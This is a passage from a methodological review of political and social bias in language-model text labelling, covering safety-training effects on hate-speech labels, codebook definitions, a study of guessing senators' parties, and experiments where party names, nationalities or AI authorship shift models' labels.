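Instruction tuning could pass on the habits of the people who wrote or labelled the examples. There is good evidence that training on labelled examples can change a model's labels. Halterman and Keith trained Mistral-7B on about 21,000 news reports from the Pakistani political violence project, each paired with the full codebook and the human label. The F1 score, weighted by category size, rose from 0.53 to 0.82. On party manifestos, where the model had to choose among 142 categories, it rose from 0.15 to 0.38. These scores measure agreement with human coders, so a model that learns from biased coders can score well by copying their bias. Mishra and colleagues' test with shuffled definitions suggests that this kind of training teaches a model to reproduce past labels more than to follow rules.

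Unlike training for one specific task, general instruction tuning uses examples of many tasks, few of them political. Ceron and colleagues classified about 2.6% of the instruction-tuning documents in the OLMo 3 data as left- or right-leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one in the instruction-tuning data and by about 4.5 to one in the preference data.

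Preference training could add bias from the political views of the people who compare answers. Developers often use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer and scores the language model's output during training. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found a clear left-leaning bias in open reward models trained on standard preference data. The paper also cites earlier work in which base models started out further right and moved left after additional training.

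Ceron and colleagues found less of a shift. The OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the later versions on the eight policy issues, although its answers were weaker and less consistent. The studies may disagree because they tested different models, or because base models, which haven't learned to follow instructions, are hard to question. Since these studies measured political opinions and reward scores, they do not show that preference ratings change the label a model gives to a manifesto sentence or a tweet.

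### Safety training

Safety training teaches a model to avoid offensive language, which could lead it to label text as harmful too rarely, or to apply that label to anything that touches on a sensitive subject. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) reported the second problem, excessive sensitivity, in tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open models on implicit hate speech.

Kotte found both kinds of error in an audit of Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct, three open models with seven billion parameters each. The audit covered six labelling tasks on tweets and four versions of the prompt, for 72 combinations in all. With a plain prompt, the error rates on the two tasks with a harmful label were:

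| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets called hateful | Offensive tweets missed | Other tweets called offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 32% | 24% | 73% | 3% |
| Mistral | 5% | 60% | 31% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7% | 53% | 26% | 18% |

A researcher using Zephyr would conclude that offensive language was rare, while one using Mistral would greatly overestimate how common hate speech was. Kotte calls the first error leniency and the second overcorrection. The errors also depend on the task. Mistral and Qwen2.5 labelled more than half of the harmless tweets hateful, but for offensive language both had higher miss rates than false-positive rates. A general tendency to flag too much would not explain both results. The models may have applied the hate speech label more broadly than the people who labelled the tweets.

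All three models labelled too few tweets about abortion as opposed and too many as neutral. In the reference labels, 67.5% of the 280 tweets opposed abortion, compared with 27.9% in Zephyr's labels and 43.9% in those of each of the other two models. Safety training that discourages taking sides could produce this result. The models may also have missed opposition that human coders recognised in a slogan or a religious phrase. The Austrian statement about assessing immigration needs raised the same difficulty.

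Kotte calls these errors "social-desirability bias", which suggests that the models learned to give socially acceptable answers. Kotte acknowledges that the audit cannot confirm this because the three models differ in base model, data and later training.

Other studies also found large differences between models. *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025) found that Gemma 3 4B, a small model, strongly tended to label political tweets offensive, regardless of language or political group, even with a persona that plays down offence. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that hate speech decisions depended heavily on the system used.

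*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared models more directly by their level of safety training. "Uncensored" models, which have very little of it, were less accurate at judging hate speech than censored models (64.1% against 69.0%), although some people expect them to be more objective. The uncensored models' labels also changed more when the prompt assigned a political persona. Both kinds of model handled irony badly, were less accurate for some target groups than for others, and reported too much confidence in their labels.

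A 2025 version of the paper reported a much larger accuracy gap, with the censored models at 78.7%. It also described safety training as a "strong ideological anchor" that made models resist personas. The published version reports only an association, and attributes the differences to the models as released rather than to safety training alone. The study is good evidence against assuming that an uncensored model will label hate speech better, but it doesn't show that safety training caused the censored models' higher accuracy, since the two groups may differ in other ways. Resistance to personas keeps labels stable when the wording of a prompt changes, but it could make a model harder to correct if its labels reflect a different definition of hate speech from the codebook's.

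### What a prompt can change

A prompt's effect is easier to establish because a researcher can change only the instructions while keeping the model and texts the same. Kotte tried adding a statement about safety and fairness, describing the model as a labelling function rather than an assistant, and allowing it to reason briefly before answering. The safety statement slightly reduced the number of hate speech labels in all three models, although it might have been expected to increase that number. On abortion, the statement lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition from 43.9% to 37.1% and raised Qwen2.5's to 46.1%. Brief reasoning raised Mistral's estimate to 53.9%, the closest any combination came to the true 67.5%, but made Qwen2.5's less accurate.

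A political persona can introduce errors of its own. Debevc and colleagues had their models judge whether the sentiment towards each of 30 topics was positive or negative. Left, right, libertarian and authoritarian personas each reduced accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, while a centrist persona reduced it by less than 3 points. They suggest that a strong political role shifts the model towards a position on the issue and away from what the text expresses. Thirty topics are too few to establish which persona lowers accuracy most.

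### The learned meaning of a category

The most important part of a labelling prompt is the definition of the category. A model asked "is this a protest?" about a news report returns a plausible answer even without a definition, so the omission can go unnoticed. A human coder would sooner or later ask whether strikes count, or how many people have to take part. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, argue that such questions used to force researchers to write precise definitions, whereas models "fail silently". They point to a large evaluation of language models on 25 social science tasks whose prompts mostly left out the definitions.

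The omission matters because different projects define the same word differently. ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence and protest, counts a protest only if at least three people take part in person and the protesters are not violent. It also excludes strikes. ACE, a scheme for extracting events from text, requires "a large number" of people but includes strikes and riots. A report that angry youths smashed shop windows therefore gets different labels under different codebooks. A model given only the word "protest" will use whatever meaning it learned in training.

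A model may not follow a codebook even when the prompt includes all of it. In their earlier work on codebooks, Halterman and Keith tested this by adding a note to a category saying that it did not apply to any document that discussed an elephant, and adding a sentence about elephants to the document. A model that followed the codebook would drop the label only when both the note and the sentence were present. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B did poorly on this test. They also became less accurate when neutral codes such as "LABEL_1" replaced the category names, although the definitions still contained everything needed to choose correctly.

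Real labels contained similar mistakes. Mistral-7B put a manifesto sentence in favour of education spending in the welfare category, even though the codebook excluded education from that category. It also labelled an event that fitted the definition of a demonstration as a rally, apparently because the word "rally" appeared in the first sentence of the report.

The word "toxic" causes the same problem. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models, from Mistral-7B to DeepSeek-V3, on posts from social media, online games, news comments and forums. Their article about the research, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), gives the example of a player who writes "you are awful at this". The message may be toxic under a gaming company's rules, which cover disruptive behaviour, but it isn't hate speech, because it doesn't attack anyone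 for their race, religion or other protected characteristic.

To find out what each model already understood by a category, researchers asked it to explain the concept in its own words, then used software to measure how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Within a dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label more accurately (correlation 0.41, 95% range 0.15 to 0.62). Three measures of whether a model had memorised the texts were not linked to more accurate labels. The result is only a correlation, and a model's explanation of a concept may not match the way it labels.

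Definitions and worked examples improved the labels only a little. With the correct definition in the prompt, average accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across all the improved prompts, only 34.8% of a model's original errors disappeared, and only 20.8% of those where the model had reported more than 90% confidence. Casanova and colleagues call this persistence "decision stickiness". Some of the persistent errors may come from the human labels. If a human coder ignored the dataset's definition, a model that correctly follows it will still count as wrong, however good the prompt. Casanova and colleagues say that the human labels may fit some other definition better than the official one.

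They also gave the models definitions taken from other datasets. Narrow definitions of hate speech led the models to underuse the harmful label by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad definitions of toxicity led them to overuse it by 9 to 13 points. The models therefore responded to definitions, but accuracy ranged only from 76.4% to 82.6%, and one wrong definition produced slightly higher accuracy than the right one. The models' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so a researcher could not have used it to detect a wrong definition.

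A possible explanation for both groups' findings is that a definition can easily make a model stricter or more lenient, but can't as easily replace the concept the model learned in training. None of these models is among the leading models of late 2026, and newer models may follow definitions more closely.

### What undisclosed training data leave unknown

The companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish their full training data, so outsiders cannot count how often a party or ethnic group appears beside hostile language, or check whether a model has already seen a test set and its labels. They also cannot find out who compared the answers in preference training or what instructions those people had. Even among the three open models that Ceron and colleagues studied, only OLMo 3 came with data for the later stages of training.

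To find out what causes a bias, researchers need to change one part of the training and keep the rest the same, as Feng and colleagues did with RoBERTa. Access to the data would not be enough. Casanova and colleagues recommend comparing base models with later versions of the same models. All nine of their models had been through instruction tuning, so they could not tell which stage determined what a model labels as toxic, or whether some errors came from deliberate safety limits.

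Several popular explanations are still conjecture. Debevc and colleagues describe the values of Western raters as the dominant explanation for models' left-leaning answers. The raters may contribute, but they cannot be the whole explanation if base models already lean left, as Ceron and colleagues found for OLMo 3. Feng and colleagues suggested that older models were more socially conservative because they had learned from books rather than the modern web, but did not test this by retraining a model without the books. Safety training could plausibly explain each error that Kotte found, by making models too lenient, too strict or too neutral. But because this explanation can fit errors in any direction, it is little help in predicting how the next model will label a text.

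## Are models less biased than people when the right answer is known?

Researchers can compare a model with people on equal terms when they know the right answer independently of both, such as the party of a politician who wrote a tweet. Petter Törnberg, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, used politicians' party membership this way in the study that researchers most often cite as evidence that models are less biased than human coders.

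The debate over accuracy began slightly earlier, when *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) scored ChatGPT against trained annotators. Such a test can't show that a model is more accurate than the trained annotators, because it treats their labels as correct.

### Guessing a senator's party

Törnberg took 500 tweets that US senators posted in the two months before the 2020 election, 250 from each party. He left out replies, retweets, tweets with links and tweets of fewer than 100 characters. The coders had to name the author's party from the text alone, making their best guess if it gave too little information. Some tweets were easy, such as those praising Donald Trump, but others, such as one mourning a friend, gave almost no clue to the author's party.

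The journal version of *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024) compared a March 2023 version of GPT-4 with three researchers who had PhDs in political science or related fields, and with ten crowd workers per tweet.

| Coder | Accuracy | Errors in 500 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.934 | 33 | 0.934 |
| Expert majority | 0.860 | 70 | 0.860 |
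| Crowd majority | 0.854 | 73 | 0.853 |

GPT-4's lead over the human coders is too large to be due to chance, and the coders were not careless. The crowd workers came from a vetted pool and had to pass control questions, and the experts had a short task that was unlikely to tire them. Törnberg also read through the errors and found no tweet where the human coders agreed on the right party and GPT-4 chose the wrong one.

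### What "equal or lower bias" meant

The claim about bias comes from an earlier preprint, *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, in which Törnberg (2023) credited the model with "equal or lower bias than the human classifiers". He measured bias by counting how often each coder answered "Democrat" and "Republican". Each party wrote half of the tweets, so a coder who favoured neither would name each about half the time. All the coders named the Democrats too often. GPT-4's lean did not differ significantly from that of the two experts in this version, and the crowd workers leaned more.

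A comparison with two experts is weak evidence that the model's lean equals that of experts in general. Requiring coders to guess a party may also have produced some of the lean. Suppose 60 of the tweets gave no clue, 30 from each party, and a coder answered "Democrat" to all of them. This alone would create an excess of 6 percentage points, which would disappear if the codebook allowed "cannot determine".

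Suppose three coders each make 33 errors, as many as GPT-4 made in the 2024 version, but each coder's errors are split differently between the parties. Counting errors would not show this difference.

| Republican tweets labelled Democratic | Democratic tweets labelled Republican | Excess of "Democrat" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 10 | 2.6 points | 0.934 |
| 17 | 16 | 0.2 points | 0.934 |
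| 33 | 0 | 6.6 points | 0.934 |

The second coder has almost no bias by Törnberg's measure, even though all its errors could be on tweets about religion. If the sample contained 60 such tweets, the coder would then get more than half of them wrong and all tweets on other subjects right. Opposite stereotypes can also cancel out, for example if the coder mistakes 16 religious Democrats for Republicans and mistakes 17 Republicans for Democrats because they write about health care.

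The 2024 version uses macro F1 to check whether a model favours one party, and Törnberg interprets GPT-4's score as a sign that it had no strong bias. But the table shows that with 33 errors and equal numbers of tweets from each party, macro F1 rounds to 0.934 however the errors are divided between the parties, so the score doesn't show whether GPT-4 favoured one.

High accuracy limits how far labels can lean toward one party. GPT-4 made 33 errors in 500 labels, so it could not have overcounted either party by more than 6.6 points, and Törnberg adds that its answers were within a few per cent of an even split. The human majorities made more errors, so more can be inferred about their lean from their accuracy and macro F1. If both scores come from the same 500 labels, the experts' majority leaned by less than 6 points and the crowd's by between 6 and 10. GPT-4 therefore probably leaned less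 than the crowd, but these figures are not enough to establish that it leaned less than the experts.

In the preprint's discussion, Törnberg generalised from GPT-4's party guesses to language models as a whole, which he described as offering "lower or equal levels of bias". But he also warned that models absorb prejudices from their training texts and that researchers must validate them on each task. Nemkova and colleagues (2025) repeat the claim of reduced bias in a paper about labelling human rights violations, although a count of party guesses doesn't measure whether a model overlooks one government's abuses more than another's. The abstract of the 2024 version no longer mentions bias, and *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, cites Törnberg only for accuracy.

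### Other countries and other tweets

The 2024 version extended the test to 11 countries, with tweets by politicians from the two largest parties in each. Most tweets were in the local language, but the instructions were in English. GPT-4 was more accurate than two conventional classifiers in every country, though not always by a statistically significant margin. Its accuracy was highest for the United States and lowest for Sweden, where politicians on Twitter rarely discuss politics. It did better on Turkish and Polish tweets than on British ones, so language alone does not explain the differences in accuracy.

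Experts and crowd workers labelled only the American tweets, so GPT-4 was not compared with people in the other ten countries, although the abstract describes it as more accurate than human coders "across all languages and country contexts". The test also included only the two largest parties. This left out most smaller parties, such as greens and the radical right, and coders may have stronger expectations about those.

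The choice of tweets also affects accuracy. Tam had Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, name the party of the person who posted each tweet in the congressional collection, and it was right 64.4% of the time. Many of those tweets had no partisan content. Törnberg's filters removed some of the least informative tweets, so his figures may overstate accuracy on political tweets in general.

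GPT-4 may also have seen some of the tweets before. They date from 2020, and its training data ran until September 2021, so it could have learned a tweet together with its author's name. *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (Le Mens and Gallego, 2023) avoided this problem by using 899 tweets that members of Congress posted after that date. GPT-4 was asked to score each tweet from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). It refused to score some, but its scores for the other 614 had a correlation of 0.90 with average ratings from an online panel of Americans. This suggests that GPT-4 can recognise political leanings in unfamiliar tweets, though it does not show how much memory helped in Törnberg's test.

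Le Mens and Gallego's results also show that an overall correlation can hide a difference between parties. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.76 overall and 0.68 for Republican tweets, but only 0.27 for Democratic ones. GPT-4's correlations for the two parties were almost equal, at 0.68 and 0.69. These figures measure agreement with human judgement, however, rather than with a known fact.

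### When stereotypes count as correct

Guessing a person's party is an unusual labelling task because stereotypes help labellers answer correctly. When one senator quoted a psalm about God's mercy in a tweet, GPT-4 and nine of ten crowd workers correctly labelled the senator "Republican". GPT-4 explained its answer by citing the party's ties to conservative Christian voters.

Suppose Republicans wrote 70 of 100 tweets that quote the Bible, Democrats wrote the other 30, and nothing else in the tweets separates the parties. A coder who always answers "Republican" is right 70 times. A coder who answers "Republican" at random 70% of the time is right about 58 times (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). The first coder is more accurate, but all 30 of its errors fall on Democrats who don't fit the stereotype, so a researcher using its labels would conclude that no Democrats quote the Bible.

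The same inference can be an error under a different codebook. Another senator tweeted in support of Down Syndrome Awareness Month. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed "Democrat", but GPT-4 correctly chose "Republican". GPT-4 explained its choice by linking the subject to opposition to abortion, although Törnberg cautions that such explanations may be after-the-fact rationalisations. If the codebook had asked whether the tweet took a position on abortion, the same reasoning would have produced a false label, because the tweet does not mention abortion. Wang and Song's test with famous names penalised a similar use of outside knowledge, because their codebook required evidence in the text.

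Newer research has found that models use cultural associations as well as political ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested GPT-4o on self-declared Republicans and Democrats on Debate.org. From a single argument, it identified the user's party with a macro F1 of 0.65, where random guessing would give 0.50. They also tested it on Reddit users, whose party they inferred from activity in partisan forums. By combining GPT-4o's most confident guesses for each user, they reached a macro F1 of 0.80 from posts in forums that weren't about politics. The model was more confident when a post about cars mentioned Tesla, or one about music mentioned Taylor Swift. These clues help on average, but they mislead the model when a user doesn't fit the association, such as a Republican who likes Taylor Swift.

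*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) examined how the sentiment of political news articles relates to the ideology that people and models assign to them. On strongly partisan topics, the relationship had the same direction in the human and model labels. On one group of election-related topics, labels from zero-shot models showed a relationship that was absent from the human labels. The paper suggests that the models were relying on superficial cues, and training on human labels reduced the effect. Relying on such cues could raise a model's score on a test of guessing party and still distort a study of news coverage.

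### Comparisons with roll-call votes

Recorded votes in Congress are another reference that doesn't depend on coders reading a text. They are usually summarised with DW-NOMINATE, a statistical method that places legislators who vote alike close together on a left-right scale. These positions are estimates and can mislead. For example, Bernie Sanders, one of the most left-wing senators, appears closer to the centre than his reputation suggests because he sometimes votes against the Democrats.

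Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, asked GPT-3.5 which senator was more conservative in each of the 5,151 possible pairs from the 2019–21 Senate. They turned the answers into a scale, which had a correlation of 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE, a scale based on senators' votes. But the prompts named each senator's party, and party alone can produce a correlation that high. If Democrats averaged −0.45 on DW-NOMINATE and Republicans +0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.12 within each party, giving every Democrat one score and every Republican another would yield a correlation of 0.97.

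The correlations within each party are more informative, at 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. Nine of the ten senators whose ranks differed most between the two scales were Republicans. Chuck Grassley, for example, was the 48th most conservative senator by votes but the 8th on GPT-3.5's scale. Wu and colleagues link these gaps to senators' public statements about Trump and his nominees, which roll-call votes do not capture. The model's scale also predicted political activists' views of the senators better than DW-NOMINATE did. GPT-3.5 may have learned the senators' reputations, which would cause errors in a study of voting but be useful in a study of how people see them.

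Wu and colleagues gave the model names rather than the texts a labelling project would use. O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, tried both with GPT-3.5. When they asked it to score senators by name, the results correlated strongly with DW-NOMINATE. When they asked it to score senators' tweets, the results for Democrats matched the scores it had given them by name, but the results for Republicans did not until they prompted the model to reason before answering. An older method based on word counts had also worked better for Democrats, so the difference may lie partly in how Republicans tweet. A researcher who used the simpler prompt would still have measured Republican senators less accurately.

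Le Mens and Gallego came closest to an ordinary labelling task. They had models score 100 tweets by each of 98 senators, without naming the author, and averaged the scores for each senator. With the best models, the averages correlated with the voting scale at more than 0.90, and the correlations were also high within each party. But a correlation can't detect a lean that affects every senator equally, because it would be the same if a model placed them all ten points too far to the right. Le Mens and Gallego did not have people score the senators' tweets, so their result is good evidence that the models were accurate, but not that they were less biased than human coders.

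## Do models judge a statement by who is said to have made it?

In Törnberg's test, coders had to identify the party. In many labelling projects, the party's name appears in or beside the text, and coders decide something else, such as whether a sentence supports or opposes immigration. In one experiment, the party's name affected how human coders in Austria made that decision. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the experiment with language models and found that the name affected their labels too, and that some models relied on it more heavily than people had.

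### Party names in the Austrian experiment

Each human coder had seen only one version of a statement, but Vallejo Vera and Driggers showed their four GPT and Llama models all five versions, one without a party name and one with each of the four party names. They reduced the 40,000 labels from the ten runs to 4,000 by majority vote for the main analysis.

The table gives the estimated change in the chance of each label, in percentage points, compared with the same statements without a name. It pools results from the four models.

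| Name added | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

The name of the centre-right People's Party had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a shift of about two points towards negative. The effect was statistically detectable only when the analysis adjusted for differences between statements. Of the four models, only GPT-3.5 showed no lean against statements attributed to the party.

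Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that the models, unlike people, responded to centrist parties as well as to those at the extremes. This contrast is uncertain because the human experiment was so small that it could have missed a shift of about ten points, and the Social Democrats' name shifted the models' labels by less than that.

Statements labelled neutral without a name offer better evidence of a difference. When the Social Democrats' name was added, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative. Human labels changed to positive and negative at similar rates. Some of the human changes were probably unrelated to the name, because different people read the versions with and without it.

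The party name also affected how closely GPT-4o agreed with the human coders. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 when statements carried the Social Democrats' name but 0.37 when the same statements carried the Freedom Party's. A researcher who validated the model only on Social Democratic texts would have overestimated how well it labels Freedom Party texts.

### Comparing the effect on models and people

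Both experiments used ordered logistic regression, whose coefficients can make a model look far more biased than a group of people when the name has shifted their labels equally. The regression assumes that each statement has a position on a hidden scale from negative to positive:

$$y^*_{ij} = \beta \cdot \text{cue}_j + \text{content}_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of the party name, $\text{content}_i$ is what the statement itself contributes, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is unexplained variation. A statement receives a positive label if $y^*$ is above an upper threshold and a negative label if it is below a lower one. The scale of $y^*$ has no observable units, so the method fixes the spread of $\varepsilon$ and measures everything else relative to it. The coefficient is therefore the party name's effect divided by the spread of $\varepsilon$.

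Ten people vary a good deal in how they read a sentence, so the divisor is large. A model's labels at temperature zero vary very little once the analysis controls for the statement, so the divisor is small and the coefficient is large. Vallejo Vera and Driggers' own estimates show the problem. With the same labels, the models' coefficient for the Greens goes from 0.56 to 2.37 when the regression accounts for differences between statements, and the Freedom Party's goes from −0.72 to −2.93.

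Suppose, for example, that a party name moves every statement one unit towards positive for people and for a model alike, but people's labels vary four times as much. The coefficient is then 1 for people and 4 for the model. The chance of a positive label changes as follows:

| Statement's position without the name | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| At the threshold for "positive" | 50% → 73% | 50% → 98% |
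| One unit below it | 27% → 50% | 2% → 50% |
| Two units below it | 12% → 27% | 0% → 2% |

The model's labels change abruptly near the threshold, while people's change gradually over a wider range. If the statements are spread evenly along a long scale, the name adds the same number of positive labels in both cases, so the bias measured by counting labels is the same even though one coefficient is four times the other.

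Predicted probabilities are a better comparison because they are on the same scale for people and models, but they depend on which statements they describe. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), an earlier version of the study, the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by 22 points for people and 45.6 points for models. The figure for models is for a statement of average content, whose label a name can easily change. The published coefficients imply that GPT-3.5 would call such a statement positive about 14% of the time without a name and 60% with the Greens' name. The 13.9 points in the table above come from a regression that pools all the statements, including those so clear that a name wouldn't change their label. Comparing that figure with the 22 points for people would wrongly suggest that people were more biased than the models.

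The published version compares people and models in one regression. Both Llama models responded more strongly to the Greens' name than people or the GPT models did. With the Freedom Party's name, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were 26.8 and 24.9 points more likely than people to choose "negative". The name probably explains only part of that gap, because the GPT models also chose "negative" more often than people when there was no name. The evidence that names influence all four models is strong, but whether they influence a model more than a person depends on the model and the party.

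### Instructions to ignore the party

Party names still changed the labels when Vallejo Vera and Driggers told the model not to take the party into account. The names of the Greens and the Social Democrats pushed labels towards positive even more than under the original prompt. The same happened when the prompt asked for the answer of an average citizen or of a citizen with little information. None of these prompts detectably changed the labels for statements without a party name, so they had changed how the model responded to the name.

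It is unknown why the instruction failed. The model still processes the name as part of the text, and an instruction that mentions the party may make it more prominent, but the experiment did not test this. Wang and Song's warning to GPT-5.6 Luna about famous names backfired in a similar way. Raising the temperature to 1 and 1.25, which makes output more random, made the Austrian labels less consistent, but the party names generally still pushed them in the same directions.

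The topic of the statement mattered more than the wording of the prompt. Vallejo Vera and Driggers drew another 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, most of them on less divisive issues where the parties had no well-known positions. They added the same party names and found no consistent difference in labels between the parties. When any party was named, GPT-3.5 gave negative labels more often and GPT-4o gave them less often.

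The result fits better with models using what they have learned about a party's position on a particular issue than with models simply favouring left-wing parties. If they simply favoured the left, the Greens' name should have helped here too. A test on miscellaneous political texts could therefore miss a large effect in texts about immigration.

*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies that found similar effects beyond Austrian parties. Park and Kim (2025) found that adding a news outlet's name to an unchanged article moved a model's label for its political bias towards the outlet's known leaning. Elbouanani and colleagues (2025) found that changing the politician named in a sentence shifted its sentiment label, though less for fictional names. In a much larger audit, Elbouanani and colleagues (2026) found that models penalised right-wing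 politicians and favoured left-wing ones. A politician named in a sentence may be its subject rather than its author, so some of this work measures bias about the person discussed.

### Nationality and AI authorship

The named source of a statement can also be a person of a particular nationality or an AI model. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, tested both kinds of source with OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each model wrote 50 short statements giving its position on each of 24 topics, including vaccine mandates, climate policy, press freedom and the war in Ukraine. All four models then rated all 4,800 statements.

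Each model had to rate its agreement with the text from 0 to 1 and give a brief explanation. In one condition, the prompt gave no source. In the other nine, it attributed the text to a person of unstated nationality, a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models by name. The ten conditions produced 192,000 ratings.

Without a source, the models mostly agreed with one another's statements, with average ratings above 0.90. When the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. The largest fall was 6.2 percentage points, in DeepSeek Reasoner, which is itself Chinese. On the three topics in international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), the falls were:

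| Model | Change in agreement when the author is "a person from China" |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral Large | −4.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

Saying that an AI wrote the text made much less difference. Compared with giving no source, it lowered agreement by 0.85 points in Mistral, 0.53 in DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 in Grok 2, and raised it by 0.6 in o3-mini. Attributing the text to an unspecified person moved agreement in the same directions, so part of the change came from naming any source. These shifts are statistically detectable because of the large number of ratings, but few project teams would notice them.

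The models' explanations suggest why nationality mattered so much more. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 0.85 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to accept the One-China Principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2 gave a statement supporting universal public healthcare 0.95 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", with the explanation that the proposal did not match the American system.

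Germani and Spitale call the overall pattern an anti-Chinese bias. They attribute it not to hostility but to the model inferring what someone of that nationality would think and then judging the statement from that viewpoint. They say later training may also have rewarded models for repeating official positions on sensitive subjects.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) gives a similar but narrower reading, that the examples show models are sensitive to whether a source fits the position attributed to it. Two other results support this reading. Chinese authorship had no visible effect on environmental topics, and on Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese author and slightly less with those attributed to an American. A general bias against Chinese sources should have lowered the ratings on these topics too.

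The experiment is limited as evidence about labels because it asked models to rate their agreement, not to apply a codebook rule. When the prompt gives the author's nationality, it may also be unclear whose agreement the question concerns. The models had written the statements and all largely agreed with them, so ratings started near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. The statements also seldom took the Chinese government's side on disputed questions, so the design could not easily separate bias against the source from a reaction to statements that did not fit the source.

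### Tests with newer models

To separate the two, a researcher needs statements on both sides of an issue and sources on both sides. Loi describes such an experiment, the preregistered study *The Argument and the Letterhead* (2026). The systems tested included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol. In separate requests, they rated the strength of opposing arguments about American AI policy, Germany's limit on government borrowing and Swiss nuclear energy. GPT-6 Sol gave these average ratings, from 0 to 1, to two of the American arguments under the names of CODEPINK, a left-wing anti-war group, and College Republicans, a conservative student organisation:

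| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.28 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.02 |

The two differences are 0.30 apart, so the effect of the name on GPT-6 Sol's ratings depended on the argument. A general preference for College Republicans would have raised both ratings by a similar amount. Newer models can evidently be affected by source names too. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also had gaps of more than 0.05 in at least one German and one Swiss comparison, while the older GPT-4o stayed below that level throughout. But every argument had a named source, so the results can't show whether the CODEPINK name lowered the national security rating or the College Republicans name raised it.

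The effect of naming an AI as the author can also vary from one text to the next. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) put human and AI model names on identical texts and had three current models judge them. In exploratory results, Claude rated a text about chess higher when the label named a rival model, while Gemini rated a text on another subject lower when it carried a rival's name. A later analysis separated label preferences that held across documents from reactions specific to one document. The consistent preferences accounted for 57% and 62% of the variation in bias for two of the judges, but only 19% for the third, Sonnet. An average over many documents would therefore be a poor guide to how a label affects Sonnet's judgement of any one of them.

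Other recent studies do find a consistent penalty for the right. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, and tested how the votes changed when the same motion was attributed to different parties. The models were biased against right-wing conservative parties in all three countries. However, the models were small or old, such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

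Before Spain's general election of November 2026, Yeste and colleagues tested whether naming a party leader as the author of a post changed a model's response to it. They took 1,075 posts by Pedro Sánchez of the Socialists, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the conservative People's Party and Santiago Abascal of the radical-right Vox, removed the leaders' and parties' names from the text, and presented every post without an author and under each of the three names. The model, gpt-oss-20b, responded as 791 invented people with different moral and cultural values, who could support a post, reject it or remain neutral.

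On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), adding the name of Sánchez or Feijóo to a statement lowered the average response by 0.10, and adding Abascal's lowered it by 0.19. Between 65% and 70% of responses did not change. The prompt gave the invented personas no political label, but the model had separately placed each of them on a left-right scale. Left-wing personas lowered their ratings most for Abascal (−0.29) and least for Sánchez (−0.05), while right-wing personas lowered theirs most for Sánchez (−0.13) and least for Feijóo (−0.05). A persona prompt can therefore produce partisan responses to names even if it never mentions politics.

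The Spanish experiment also exposed a weakness in tests that swap names. At least 46% of the posts were implausible under one of the three names, for instance because the supposed author would have been attacking himself. The penalty was largest for implausible pairings and smallest when the post carried its true author's name. The posts in these groups also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The random party names in the Austrian experiment created unlikely pairings too, and such tests may overstate the problem for a project that uses real party names.

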